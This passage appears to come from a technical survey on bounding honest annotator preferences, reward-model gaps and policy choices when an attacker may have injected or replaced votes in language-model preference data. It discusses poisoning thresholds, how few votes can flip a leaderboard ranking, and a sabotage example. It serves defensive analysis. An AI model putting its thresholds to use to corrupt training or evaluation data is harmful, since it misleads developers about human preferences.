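In the running example, 700 of 1,000 votes are for A, and λ is 0.10. If someone injected 100 votes for A, 600 of the 900 honest votes favour A, or 66.7%. If the 100 injected votes were all for B, A's honest share is 700 out of 900, or 77.8%. With replacement, A's original share could be as low as 60%, if 100 votes for B were changed to A, or as high as 80%, if 100 votes for A were changed to B.

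Horowitz and Manski prove that these bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them is the honest share in some scenario that produces exactly the observed votes. For example, under injection the honest share could be 75% if 675 of the 900 honest votes and 25 of the 100 injected votes favour A, which gives the observed total of 700. Only a further assumption could exclude that scenario.

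| Cap on corruption, λ | Honest share if replaced | Honest share if injected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 70% |
| 0.05 | 65–75% | 68.4–73.7% |
| 0.10 | 60–80% | 66.7–77.8% |
| 0.20 | 50–90% | 62.5–87.5% |
| 0.30 | 40–100% | 57.1–100% |
| 0.40 | 30–100% | 50–100% |
| 0.70 | 0–100% | 0–100% |

These figures apply λ to a single pair. If a 10% cap covers the whole dataset, the attacker can put all the corruption into one of the three pairs, so each pair's interval widens to the one in the 0.30 row. But the three honest shares could not all be as low as 40%, because the attacker has only enough replacements to move one pair that far. Random assignment of annotators justifies using the narrower intervals when the attacker controls accounts but cannot edit the database.

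According to *Identification and Estimation with Contaminated Data*, other recorded details, such as the topic of each prompt, cannot narrow the bounds unless the analyst knows something about how the errors are distributed across them. Verifying votes does help, and Molinari lists several extensions of the bounds to partly verified data. Suppose an audit confirms that 650 of the 700 votes for A are genuine. With λ still at 0.10, at most 50 of A's votes can be corrupt, so the lower bound rises from 60% to 65% under replacement and from 66.7% to 68.4% under injection.

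### When the majority could be false

The votes no longer establish that most honest annotators prefer A once λ reaches 0.20 under replacement or 0.40 under injection. A leads B by 400 votes in 1,000. Switching a vote from B to A adds two to that lead, so 200 switched votes could account for all of it. Injecting a vote for A adds one, so it would take 400 injected votes. In general, the thresholds are Q − 1/2 for replacement and 2Q − 1 for injection.

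Horowitz and Manski's identification breakdown point is a different threshold, the λ at which a quantity's bounds first reach either end of its logical range. For a choice share, it is the smaller of Q and 1 − Q in both models, which is 0.30 here. At that level the analyst can no longer rule out that honest annotators unanimously prefer A, as they do in the sabotage history described earlier. The lower bound remains informative until λ reaches 0.70, when the votes become completely uninformative.

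So the breakdown point can be a poor guide to whether a majority is safe. If A wins 95% of the votes, the breakdown point is only 0.05, because with that much corruption the honest votes could all favor A. But A keeps its majority until λ reaches 0.45 under replacement or 0.90 under injection. Jörg Stoye later extended the concept to give any claim about a quantity its own breakdown point, as *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* (Masten and Poirier, 2017) explains. For the claim that most honest annotators prefer A to B, the breakdown points are the 0.20 and 0.40 above.

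### Ratings, medians and means

The approach also works for numerical ratings. With injected data, the honest median lies between the (1 − λ)/2 and (1 + λ)/2 quantiles of the observed ratings. With replaced data, it lies between the 1/2 − λ and 1/2 + λ quantiles. If the observed ratings are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and λ is 0.10, the honest median is between 45 and 55 under injection and between 40 and 60 under replacement.

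To bound the mean under injection, the analyst drops the highest tenth of the ratings for the lower bound and the lowest tenth for the upper bound, which again gives 45 to 55. Under replacement, the analyst must also fill in the overwritten ratings with the lowest or highest possible value, which widens the interval to 40.5 to 59.5. If the scale had no upper limit, the upper bound on the mean would be infinite under replacement but finite under injection.

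Horowitz and Manski applied the formulas to a US survey of household incomes in 1989, in which the Census Bureau had filled in missing answers with estimates. The published figures put 51.5% of households below $30,000. With λ at 12.1%, the injection formula gave a share between 44.8% and 58.6% among households that had answered in full. For all households, they used the replacement formula, since households that don't answer may have unusual incomes, and the share was between 39.4% and 63.6%.

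### Fixing the truth or fixing the data

Robust statistics addresses the opposite question, which is how far corruption could move an estimate when the honest distribution is fixed. Molinari describes this as an inquiry made before collecting the data, whereas Horowitz and Manski ask what an analyst can conclude afterwards. The answers differ even for a single choice share. If a tenth of the votes are injected, an honest share of 70% could produce an observed share anywhere from 63% to 73%, while an observed share of 70% is consistent with an honest share anywhere from 66.7% to 77.8%.

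The difference is larger for the mean. As described earlier, one bad record can move the mean of a thousand salaries arbitrarily far. But suppose the salaries have been collected, and their mean is $50,000, the lowest is $20,000 and the highest is $200,000. If one of the thousand is an injected record, the mean of the other 999 must lie between about $49,850 and $50,030, because the injected salary must itself be between $20,000 and $200,000.

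Horowitz and Manski argue that analysts should report the interval. Under the assumptions of robust statistics, the honest quantity is not identified, so they see no clear reason to estimate it with a single number. A researcher can compute a point estimate without naming a cap λ, but they respond that its maximum error is then unknown, and that with a cap the estimate adds nothing to the interval. The best single number can also depend on λ. With 10% injection, the estimate with the smallest worst-case error is the middle of the interval, 72.2%, which is off by at most 5.6 percentage points, while the observed 70% could be off by as much as 7.8.

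A robust statistician can object that these intervals ignore what researchers often know about honest data. Ordinary measurement errors have a characteristic shape, so corruption that distorts it is partly visible. *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) describes a regression problem in which estimates converge to the truth even when nearly all the records have contaminated noise. Not knowing the corrupted share need not make a point estimate worse either, but it can make the estimate's accuracy harder to determine. Earlier work studied data in which some records have shifted averages but all have the same bell-shaped noise, and showed that the best point estimates converge equally fast whether or not the share is known. Wang, Chai and Gao prove in *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (2026) that confidence intervals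 for such data must be wider when the share is unknown. For the average of bell-shaped data under general injection, the best valid interval is exponentially wider when the share is unknown, according to *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals* (2024).

This reply is much weaker for individual votes, because each vote is either for A or for B and the data have no shape for corruption to distort. Cho, Luo and Gao (2025), in *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion*, consider data in which 10% of answers are "yes". Honest people may say yes 10% of the time, or they may never say yes and an attacker may have injected the 10%. A statistician who cannot rule out either case needs an interval at least 10 percentage points long, however many answers there are. This holds even if the data are clean, because the statistician doesn't know that they are.

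Several answers from each person can restore some shape. Suppose n people each give m answers, and the honest ones all have the same probability of choosing A, not too close to 0 or 1. Cho and colleagues show that the best interval that doesn't use the true corrupted share ε has a length of order

(1/√m) × (1/√(ln n) + 1/√(ln(1/ε))) + 1/m.

Collecting more answers per person narrows this interval much faster than recruiting more people. Going from a thousand people to a million reduces the 1/√(ln n) term by only 29%. The method also assumes that honest people have similar tastes. If they form two groups with opposite tastes, it could misclassify the smaller group as contamination.

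### Why votes alone never reveal corruption

The observed share Q lies inside both intervals for any votes and any cap. Horowitz and Manski conclude that an analyst who assumes only a cap can never reject the hypothesis of no corruption, because the honest distribution may be the observed one.

A cap on the corrupted share assumes nothing about how honest people vote, so under the cap alone, the votes can't show that any of them are corrupt. If ten thousand votes arrived within a minute, all for A, an analyst would suspect a script, but only because of a further belief that honest people don't vote that way. The votes can't confirm the cap either. If the analyst assumes at most 5% corruption and the true figure is 25%, the votes are still compatible with the assumption.

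Corruption becomes testable when the analyst adds a model of honest choices. As shown earlier, every Bradley-Terry reward misses at least one of the three shares in the running example by at least 6 percentage points. If the analyst assumes that honest people follow Bradley-Terry and that an attacker replaced at most 5% of the votes on each pair, no distribution of honest votes is consistent with the observed shares. At least one of the two assumptions must be false, but the data do not show which.

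Manski similarly distinguishes assumptions about missing answers, which data cannot refute, from assumptions about the whole population, which data may refute. A cap on corruption resembles the first kind because it concerns an error the analyst never observes, while Bradley-Terry restricts the honest choices.

### Where a value for λ could come from

λ cannot be estimated from the votes, so it has to come from other information. Horowitz and Manski took theirs from survey records. The Census Bureau had failed to interview 4.5% of households, and at most another 7.6% had given incomplete answers, for a total of at most 12.1%. Developers sometimes have comparable records. Suppose an annotation firm hired 8 of its 200 annotators without checking their identities, and everyone judged the same number of comparisons. An analyst who trusts the other 192 could set λ to 0.04.

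Error rates in other datasets are a rougher guide. Horowitz and Manski quote a robust statistics textbook by Frank Hampel and colleagues, which puts gross errors at 1–10% of routine data. In the two datasets with known spammers described earlier, spammers made up 15% and 19% of the annotators. If they cast the same proportion of the votes, a 70% majority would survive even under replacement, though only barely in the second dataset.

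*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites higher estimates, including one that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text and a study in which 34% of participants on the recruitment site Prolific admitted using them for open-ended questions. If 34% of the comparisons were also unreliable, the honest share for A would lie between 54.5% and 100% under injection, and between 36% and 100% under replacement. Both estimates concern written answers, and workers have more reason to use a language model for those than for choosing between two responses. A worker who lets a model choose probably isn't trying to mislead anyone, so the worst case is also unlikely. But error rates for careless workers do not bound the share of comparisons an attacker could corrupt, because an attacker may control far more accounts.

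A detector with known error rates can also provide a cap. Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, study how to estimate the share of texts that are, say, toxic when language models do the labelling. Applied to corrupted votes, their formulas are

corrupted share ≤ share flagged / a, and corrupted share ≥ (share flagged + b − 1) / b,

where a is the smallest share of corrupted votes that the detector might catch and b is the smallest share of honest votes that it might correctly leave alone. Suppose it flags 3% of the votes, catches at least half of the corrupted ones and flags at most 1% of the honest ones. The corrupted share is then between 2% and 6%, so λ can be 0.06. If the detector might catch only a tenth of the corrupted votes, λ rises to 0.30.

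The catch rate has to come from outside the dataset. Chen and colleagues prove that without this outside calibration, the corrupted share could be anything from 0 to 1, even if several models agree on every item, because the models may make the same mistakes. A catch rate measured on known spammers may greatly overstate how often attackers are caught, since attackers can adapt to the detector.

### Reporting conclusions without choosing λ

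When nobody can defend a particular λ, an analyst can report how much corruption would overturn each conclusion. Masten and Poirier recommend this approach of starting from a conclusion and finding the weakest assumptions that support it. A report on the running example could state that most honest annotators prefer A to B as long as replaced votes make up less than 20% of that pair's votes, or injected votes less than 40%. Readers can then apply their own beliefs about the attacker.

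The breakdown point is estimated from the data, so it has a margin of error. If A receives 700 of 1,000 votes, a one-sided 95% confidence limit puts A's share at 67.6% or more. The breakdown point is therefore at least 17.6% for replacement and 35.2% for injection. A one-sided limit is appropriate because the risk is overstating how much corruption the conclusion can withstand.

With two kinds of corruption, the breakdown point becomes a line, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. If a fraction s of the stored votes were injected and a fraction t replaced, A's majority is safe as long as

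s/2 + t < 0.20.

Injecting 20% and replacing 10% would together be just enough to eliminate it. Claims about several pairs are more fragile, because an attacker needs to overturn only one. If the cap applies to the whole dataset, the attacker can concentrate on one pair, so the claim that all three majorities are genuine fails at 6.7% replacement or 13.3% injection.

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, calculate a similar threshold for leaderboards. As noted earlier, they found that removing two votes changed the top model on Chatbot Arena. Their method estimates how much each vote affects the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the ranking. If the order changes, an attacker could have determined the original order by injecting just those votes. The search can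 miss a smaller set of votes that would also change the order, so the ranking may be more fragile than the result suggests. Rankings from MT-bench, which uses expert annotators and carefully designed prompts, were notably more robust.

A reader still has to judge whether a threshold such as 20% is high or low. Masten and Poirier faced this problem when they used survey data from Uganda to study whether young men who avoided abduction by rebels later earned more. Their estimate suggested that these men did, but unmeasured differences that shifted the chance of abduction by 4.1 percentage points could have overturned that conclusion. Leaving age out of the analysis shifted the chance by up to 6.25 points, and leaving out household size shifted it by up to 4.03, so they judged the conclusion fragile. An analyst of preference data could similarly compare 20% with the share of bad votes that audits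 have found in earlier projects. Masten and Poirier acknowledge that there is no settled way to choose such a benchmark.

### Misfit and missing pairs

Misfit does not affect these intervals, because they do not depend on a reward model. They hold even if the honest annotators are inattentive or divided, or if their preferences form a cycle. In the medical example, no Bradley-Terry reward fits the three shares, but the analyst can still bound each one. If the correct answer beats the one with the wrong dose in 75% of votes and an attacker replaced at most 5% of the votes, the honest share is between 70% and 80%. That share includes votes from honest annotators who overlooked the wrong dose.

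Many preference datasets compare each pair of responses only once, so an individual pair has no meaningful share to bound. The formulas still apply to averages over many pairs. For example, if the longer answer wins 60% of all comparisons and λ is 0.05, it wins between 55% and 65% of honest comparisons under replacement, and between 57.9% and 63.2% under injection.

The intervals are useless for pairs that nobody compared. If annotators had never compared A with C, the honest share for A could be anything from 0 to 100%, even with no corruption. Unanimous votes for A over B and for B over C would not narrow that range, because without a model of choice the same honest people could prefer C to A.

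## Bounds that also assume a reward model, and when they mislead

Bradley-Terry can narrow the range even for a pair that nobody compared, because score differences add. Suppose A beats B in 70% of comparisons, B beats C in 70%, nobody compared A with C, and an attacker replaced at most 10% of the votes on each pair. The honest shares lie between 60% and 80%, so A's score exceeds B's by between ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405 and ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.386, and the same limits apply to B's lead over C. A's score therefore exceeds C's by between 0.81 and 2.77, and honest people would choose A over C in 69% to 94% of comparisons.

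This precision depends on Bradley-Terry being right. If the annotators were the two honest groups described earlier and the analyst allowed for 5% replaced votes, the same calculation would put the share between 78% and 90%, although the true share is 70%. The analyst could not detect the misspecification with any test of fit, because these data contain no cycle.

### Limits that add up along paths

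Let Q be the observed share for response i over response j, and let ε now be the largest share of any one pair's votes that an attacker could have replaced. If honest people follow Bradley-Terry, then

ln((Q − ε) / (1 − Q + ε)) ≤ r_i − r_j ≤ ln((Q + ε) / (1 − Q − ε)).

There is no upper limit if Q + ε reaches 1, and no lower limit if Q − ε reaches 0. For injected votes, the analyst uses the interval for injection instead.

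A graph combines these limits. It has an arrow from each response to every response that annotators compared it with, and the arrow's length is the largest lead the first can have over the second, so some lengths are negative. A's lead over C cannot exceed the total length of any path from A to C, so the best upper limit is the length of the shortest path. The lower limit is minus the length of the shortest path from C to A. Standard algorithms such as Bellman-Ford find both, even with thousands of responses.

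In the running example with ε = 0.10, the direct arrow from A to C (length 1.386) is shorter than the path through B (2.773), so A leads C by at most 1.386. From C to A, the path through B (−0.811) is shorter than the direct arrow (−0.405), so A leads C by at least 0.811. The upper bound comes from the direct votes and the lower bound from the votes involving B. Every value between these bounds is possible, so the assumptions imply nothing tighter.

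If a path returns to its starting point with a negative total length, the limits require a response to score below itself. No reward can satisfy them, so the identified set is empty. At ε = 0.05, the path from A to C to B to A has length 1.099 − 0.619 − 0.619 = −0.139. This is the conflict noted earlier between Bradley-Terry and a 5% cap.

Sampling error adds further uncertainty. Cho and Russell (2019), in *Simple Inference on Functionals of Set-Identified Parameters Defined by Linear Moments*, study sets defined by linear inequalities, where two linear programs give the lowest and highest values of a quantity such as A's lead over C. The shortest-path calculation is a special case. Cho and Russell show when an analyst can build a valid confidence interval by resampling the data and solving both programs each time. In their main simulation, this took about ten seconds with 400 parameters.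 The method requires each program to have a unique solution, which can fail when two paths give the same limit. As a rough guide, with 1,000 comparisons per pair and a 5% risk of error at each end, the interval from 0.81 to 1.39 in the running example widens to about 0.67 to 1.54.

### A narrow set from a bad fit

The identified set shrinks quickly as the analyst allows for less corruption.

| Replaced votes allowed per pair | A's lead over C | Implied share for A over C | Share without a reward model |
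|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.40–1.73 | 60–85% | 55–85% |
| 10% | 0.81–1.39 | 69–80% | 60–80% |
| 8% | 0.98–1.27 | 73–78% | 62–78% |
| 6% | 1.15 | 76% | 64–76% |
| 5% | no value fits | no value fits | 65–75% |

At a cap of 8%, the analyst would report that honest people choose A over C between 73% and 78% of the time. If the annotators were two honest groups, that range is wrong, because nobody tampered with the votes and the true share is the observed 70%. The cap is correct, so the error comes entirely from assuming Bradley-Terry. The interval excludes the true share for every cap from 6% to about 9.5%, and the narrowest intervals are the furthest from it.

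The interval is narrow because the votes fit the model badly. In the next table, the cap stays at 8% and the A–B and B–C shares stay at 70%, while only the observed A–C share changes. Bradley-Terry fits the first row exactly.

| Observed share for A over C | A's lead over C | Width |
|---|---|---|
| 84.5% | 1.18–2.51 | 1.33 |
| 77% | 0.98–1.73 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.98–1.27 | 0.29 |
| 65% | 0.98–0.99 | 0.02 |
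| 64% | no value fits | none |

As the A–C share falls, the direct votes lower the upper limit, but the votes involving B keep the lower limit at 0.98. An analyst who judged the data by the width of the interval would prefer the 65% dataset, which is one percentage point away from refuting the assumptions. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) finds the same pattern in a general class of models. When researchers fix a bound on misspecification, the identified set narrows as the observed violation of the model gets worse. The paper calls this counter-intuitive and proposes confidence intervals that widen instead.

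Molinari warns that a very tight set doesn't necessarily mean the data are informative, and gives an example from Ponomareva and Tamer. Suppose a survey records incomes only in brackets, and researchers assume that average income rises in a straight line with years of schooling. The line has to pass between the average lower and upper ends of the brackets at every level of schooling. If those averages curve enough, hardly any straight line fits between them, however wide the brackets are. The researchers then get a precise slope because the true relationship isn't a straight line.

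Even a tiny error can empty the set of values that fit the data. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (Kaido and Molinari, 2024) analyses two firms that each decide whether to enter a market. Sometimes there is room for only one firm and the model does not specify which one enters, so the data narrow the firms' payoffs to a curve of possible values. If researchers miscode one yes-or-no characteristic in any positive fraction of markets, no values fit. The model requires both firms to enter in exactly 25% of the markets coded "no", and the miscoded markets lower the observed rate to slightly below 25%.

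### Sets that are never empty

One remedy is to replace the single pseudo-true reward with a set. Bradley-Terry with a cap on corruption resembles the entry model, because each reward allows a range of observed shares and the model doesn't specify what the attacker does within that range. For each reward, Kaido and Molinari's method finds the predicted distribution closest to the data in Kullback-Leibler divergence. The pseudo-true set contains the rewards that minimize this divergence. The set is never empty, and it equals the identified set whenever some reward fits the data.

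In the entry example, the pseudo-true set keeps its curved shape after the miscoding, but Kaido and Molinari's general theorem does not guarantee this. The theorem rules out the set suddenly becoming much larger when the data change slightly, but not its collapse to a point. In the running example with a 5% cap, the method returns a single reward, in which A leads C by about 1.16. The set is no longer empty, but it still suggests far more certainty than the votes justify.

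Andrews and Kwon (2024), in *Misspecified Moment Inequality Models*, instead relax the inequalities by the smallest amount that lets at least one parameter value satisfy them all. If the limits are written as choice shares, a 5% cap has to rise by about one percentage point, and A's lead over C is then 1.15. If they are written as log odds, the smallest equal relaxation gives a lead of 1.145. Andrews and Kwon's confidence sets for this kind of target avoid the spurious precision of standard ones.

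At 8%, both methods still return the misleading interval from 0.98 to 1.27, because some reward fits the data and no relaxation is necessary. Kaido notes in *Discussion* that mild misspecification can leave the identified set non-empty, and that existing tests often fail to detect it. Andrews and Kwon therefore warn that passing a specification test is not evidence that the model is right, and they develop additional diagnostics.

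*Nonparametric Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Discrete Response Models* (2026) suggests reporting the posterior probability that the identified set is empty. With a flat prior and 1,000 comparisons per pair, and with each pair's votes split 70 to 30, this probability is roughly 88% at a 5% cap and 1% at an 8% cap. More votes would push the second figure towards zero, even if the votes came from two honest groups and Bradley-Terry were false. The probability tests Bradley-Terry and the cap together, and if the cap is generous, honest disagreement can be counted as corruption.

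### Along the falsification frontier

Masten and Poirier (2018), in *Salvaging Falsified Instrumental Variable Models*, argue against reporting the usual estimate after a model fails a test. They answer the objection that a large enough sample will reject any model by arguing that weak enough assumptions are never rejected. They also cite a comparison by Heckman and Hotz, in which estimates from models that failed specification tests were much further from experimental results than estimates from models that passed.

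Their alternative starts from the falsification frontier, which in the running example is the line ε + δ = 0.06, where δ is the honest misfit. The analyst computes the identified set at every point on the line and reports the union of these sets, which Masten and Poirier call the falsification adaptive set. *The Markup falsification Adaptative Set* (2026) applies the same idea to estimates of how far firms' prices exceed their costs.

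Only one reward comes within 6 percentage points of all three observed shares, so the reward is the same everywhere on the frontier. In it, A leads C by 1.15, which predicts a share of 76%. The honest share for A over C varies along the frontier, from the observed 70% if misfit explains the whole discrepancy to 76% if corruption does. The falsification adaptive set for that share therefore runs from 70% to 76%. It includes the truth under two honest groups and under replacement on every pair, which the interval from 73% to 78% does not.

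Masten and Poirier call their set optimistic because it assumes that the model is only as wrong as the data require. In the sabotage history, the attackers replaced 30% of the votes and the honest share is 100%, far outside the set. Masten and Poirier also stress that one can't tell from the frontier which assumption failed. Even if the data had required a much larger δ than ε, that would not make misfit the more likely cause.

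For this reason they recommend checking how far beyond the frontier each conclusion still holds. A reward is compatible with the votes if it comes within ε + δ of every observed share, so the analyst can reuse the limits from the first table with ε + δ in place of the cap. Every compatible reward puts A above C when ε + δ is between 0.06 and 0.20. The claim that A leads C by more than 1 holds only between 0.060 and about 0.078, and the claim that A leads by more than 1.2 never holds, because the lead is only 1.15 even on the frontier.

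### Two repairs, two answers

An analyst can also drop some comparisons instead of relaxing every limit a little. With a 5% cap, no reward fits all three pairs, but a reward can fit any two. Dropping A–C gives A a lead over C of between 1.24 and 2.20, which means that honest people choose A over C at least 78% of the time. Dropping A–B or B–C instead gives a lead of between 0.62 and 1.10, which means that they choose A at most 75% of the time. These intervals do not overlap, although both come from the same votes, cap and model.

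*Discordant Relaxations of Misspecified Models* (Kédagni, Li and Mourifié, 2021) proves that for a broad class of models, such conflicts exist whenever the data refute the full model. Researchers often leave out some restrictions because the set of values satisfying all of them is too hard to compute. They regard the result as cautious because fewer restrictions can only enlarge the set, but this reasoning fails if no value satisfies every restriction. The location of the larger set then depends on which restrictions the researcher kept.

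The choice can even produce a single exact answer. In the example with a 5% cap, one source of evidence requires A's lead over C to be at least 1.24, and the other requires it to be at most 1.10. If an analyst imposes only two weighted averages of their intervals, one with 86% of the weight on the path through B and the other with 5%, the first requires a lead of at least about 1.15 and the second a lead of at most about 1.15, which leaves only that value. Other weights could give any other value between 1.10 and 1.24. Kédagni and colleagues prove a general version of this result for bounds that cross.

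They propose considering every minimum relaxation, which is a set of restrictions that fits the data but would no longer fit if the analyst restored any dropped restriction. A conclusion is robust if it is compatible with every minimum relaxation, and the union of their identified sets gives a robust bound. Here there are three minimum relaxations, each of which drops one pair. A's lead over C is then between 0.62 and 1.10 or between 1.24 and 2.20, so A scores above C in every case. But A may not score above B, because without the A–B votes its lead could be anywhere from −0.48 to 0.48.

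This method treats each pair as either fully reliable (up to the cap) or useless, while Masten and Poirier's method relaxes all of them gradually. Dropping a whole pair makes sense if an attacker had access to only one pair, but it poorly describes two honest groups, whose disagreement affects every pair.

Using the data to choose a repair also causes undercoverage if the analysis then ignores that choice. In simulations for *Inference After Model Refutation* (2026), a procedure that did this covered one target value only half the time and never covered another, disconnected target. Robust procedures avoid this problem but support fewer conclusions. In one comparison, a robust set showed that a quantity was positive in 36% of simulated datasets, compared with 84% for the ordinary interval.

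### Dropping the logistic curve

Between Bradley-Terry and no model at all, an analyst can keep the idea of a reward and drop the logistic formula. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, assumes only that

probability of choosing A over B = Φ(r_A − r_B),

where the link function Φ is unknown but never decreases, and is the same for every pair. Under Bradley-Terry, Φ is the logistic function σ. *Sign-SZPO* (2025) makes a similar assumption for training over sequences of actions, requiring only that preferences be positively related to rewards.

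The running example can then be explained without corruption. Suppose 60% of votes are coin tosses and the other 40% always go to the better response, however small its lead. Φ then equals 70% for every positive gap, and all three shares fit exactly. (If Φ had to keep rising with the gap, A's share over C would have to be slightly above 70%.) The majorities determine the order A, B, C but not the sizes of the gaps, so B could be almost as good as A or almost as bad as C.

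A model that leaves the link unknown also allows for random label flips. If every label is flipped with the same probability ρ, with ρ below one half, the observed link is ρ + (1 − 2ρ)Φ, which is still nondecreasing, so the analyst does not need to know ρ. In a Bradley-Terry fit, the flips shrink the gaps, as shown earlier, and can be mistaken for misfit.

To train a policy, a developer needs to know more than the order of the rewards but less than the full reward. Kallus limits how far the policy may move from the starting model, instead of subtracting a penalty of τ for each unit of movement. Doubling every reward then leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. If A has a reward of 2 and C has a reward of 0, the best policy is different when B has a reward of 1.9 than when it has a reward of 0.1.

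Data with enough variety can reveal those relative sizes. Suppose Φ is strictly increasing and A beats B in the same share of votes as B beats C. The two gaps must then be equal, so A's lead over C is twice its lead over B, and the A–C votes show the value of Φ at twice the gap. Repeating this with many triples and smaller gaps traces the whole curve. Kallus's theorem requires compared triples with gaps across the whole range, including arbitrarily small ones, which three responses to one prompt cannot provide.

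Kallus gives several ways to learn the policy. For each candidate policy, the simplest method computes the score differences the policy implies and finds the non-decreasing link that best explains the votes. It then keeps the policy with the highest likelihood. The learned policy converges to the best policy under further conditions, including that the policy class contains it. Kallus presents the experiments, on synthetic data and a small language model setup, as proof of concept.

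Kallus still assumes one link for every pair and interprets departures from the common reward as random noise in individual judgements. If 30% of voters sincerely prefer C, the method can fit their votes perfectly while treating them as noise around the majority's reward, and it does the same with saboteurs' votes. It also cannot detect the earlier attack that raised B's apparent score, because those votes fit Bradley-Terry and therefore an unknown link too.

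Uneven attention can break the assumption. In Xing's example, A beats B in 60% of comparisons, A beats C in 60%, and B beats C in 88%. The majorities put A first and C last, so A's lead over C must be larger than B's, yet A beats C less often than B does. No single link can produce these shares. An analyst who assumed a single link and blamed tampering would have to accept that at least 14% of the votes on A–C and B–C had been replaced, although every annotator was honest.

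Letting attention differ from pair to pair restores the correct order, as long as annotators have no default habits. But that order relies on two 60% majorities, and an attacker who could replace 10% of the votes on either pair could have turned an even split into that majority. If each pair also had its own default, the votes could not rule out any reward, as Xing proved.

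## Choosing a policy when several explanations remain

A developer has to choose a policy even when the votes fit many reward functions. Sometimes the choice is easy because those reward functions all favour the same response.

### When every reward picks the same response

In the running example, the Bradley-Terry bounds with a 10% cap on replaced votes put A ahead of B by at least 0.41 and ahead of C by at least 0.81. Every reward in the identified set scores A highest, so always producing A is best whichever of them is true.

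With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy also depends on the size of the leads. With equal starting probabilities and τ = 1, the best policy produces A between 47% and 62% of the time, depending on the reward. With τ = 0.1, the range is 98% to almost 100%. The calculations below omit the penalty unless they mention τ.

A policy can be close to optimal under every remaining reward even when the rewards disagree about which action is best. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) gives an example with two possible rewards. Under one, the first action is worth 1 and the second 0. Under the other, the second action is worth 1 and the first slightly less, say 0.95. No action is best under both, but a developer who always takes the first loses at most 0.05.

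### When the cause decides

In other cases the best response depends on whether the dissenters are sincere. Suppose 70% of the annotators in the running example value A, B and C at 1, 0.9 and 0. The other 30% vote like people who value them at 0, 0.9 and 1. Every vote follows these rankings, so each pair splits 70 to 30 as before.

The comparisons are identical whether the 30% are sincere or saboteurs. If they are sincere, the average values are 0.7 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.3 for C, so B is best. If they are saboteurs and all honest people share the majority's values, the values are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C, so A is best.

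The Bradley-Terry fit ranks A first either way because it orders responses by their average wins. With τ = 0.1 and equal starting probabilities, the trained policy produces A 99.7% of the time, which loses about 0.2 per response if the minority is sincere. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ranking by average wins tends to favour compromises that everyone finds acceptable. B is such a compromise, but it loses to A because the votes do not record that the majority prefers A by only 0.1.

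Using the average as the goal is a value judgement. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies it with a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If a society's preferences follow the axioms of expected utility, and it is indifferent between two outcomes whenever all its members are, then it must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities, though the theorem does not specify the weights.

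The cause matters here only because both groups like B so much. If everyone valued B at 0.6, A would be best under either explanation (0.7 against 0.6, or 1 against 0.6). The cause starts to matter when B's value passes 0.7, but the votes are the same on either side of that point, so an analyst can't tell from them whether the cause matters.

### Worst-case reward and minimax regret

Manski (2026) describes how decision theory handles such choices in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*. The analyst lists the possible explanations and the value of each option under each. An option is dominated if another is at least as good under every explanation and better under some. C is worse than B whether or not the minority is sincere, so the analyst can discard C. Decision theorists agree on that step, but not on how to choose between A and B.

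One approach is to maximise the worst-case reward, which means choosing the policy whose lowest value under any explanation is highest. Another is minimax regret, which means choosing the policy whose largest regret under any explanation is smallest. A policy's regret under an explanation is the difference between the best policy's value and its own value under that explanation.

| Policy | Value if the 30% are sincere | Value if they are malicious | Worst-case reward | Largest regret |
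|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Always B | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Always C | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A one third of the time, otherwise B | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.067 |

Let p be the probability of producing A. The regret is 0.2p if the minority is sincere and 0.1(1 − p) if it is malicious. Raising p increases the first and lowers the second, so the worst-case regret is smallest when they are equal, at p = 1/3. Maximising worst-case reward instead means always producing B, because any use of A lowers the reward if the minority is sincere.

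Manski gives a general formula for dividing a population between two treatments. If A's value lies between L_A and U_A, and B's between L_B and U_B, minimax regret assigns B the share

(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)].

Here that is 0.2/(0.2 + 0.1), or two thirds. The mix is not the best policy under either explanation, but it avoids the larger loss from committing to the wrong response.

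Neither criterion is the correct one. *Individualized Decision-Making Under Partial Identification* (2021) also finds that the two can disagree, and concludes that no single concept of optimality applies to all such decisions. In Manski's view, an analyst can call a choice among undominated options reasonable but not optimal.

### A robust framework for reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli build a general framework on the same idea. Each piece of feedback is a constraint on the true reward, for example that one response scores at least as high as another. The feasible set contains every reward that satisfies all the constraints. The developer also specifies an application, meaning what the reward is for, and a loss L(r, x) for making choice x when r is the true reward. The robust choice is the x that minimises

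the largest L(r, x) over all rewards r in the feasible set.

When the goal is to choose a policy, the loss is regret, so the robust choice is the minimax-regret policy. Most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward from the feasible set and treat it as the true one.

Lazzati and Metelli call the remaining worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for the application. With the two explanations above, it is 0.067 for choosing a response and 0.15 for estimating how much better A is than B. A is either 0.1 better or 0.2 worse than B, so the safest estimate is the midpoint, −0.05.

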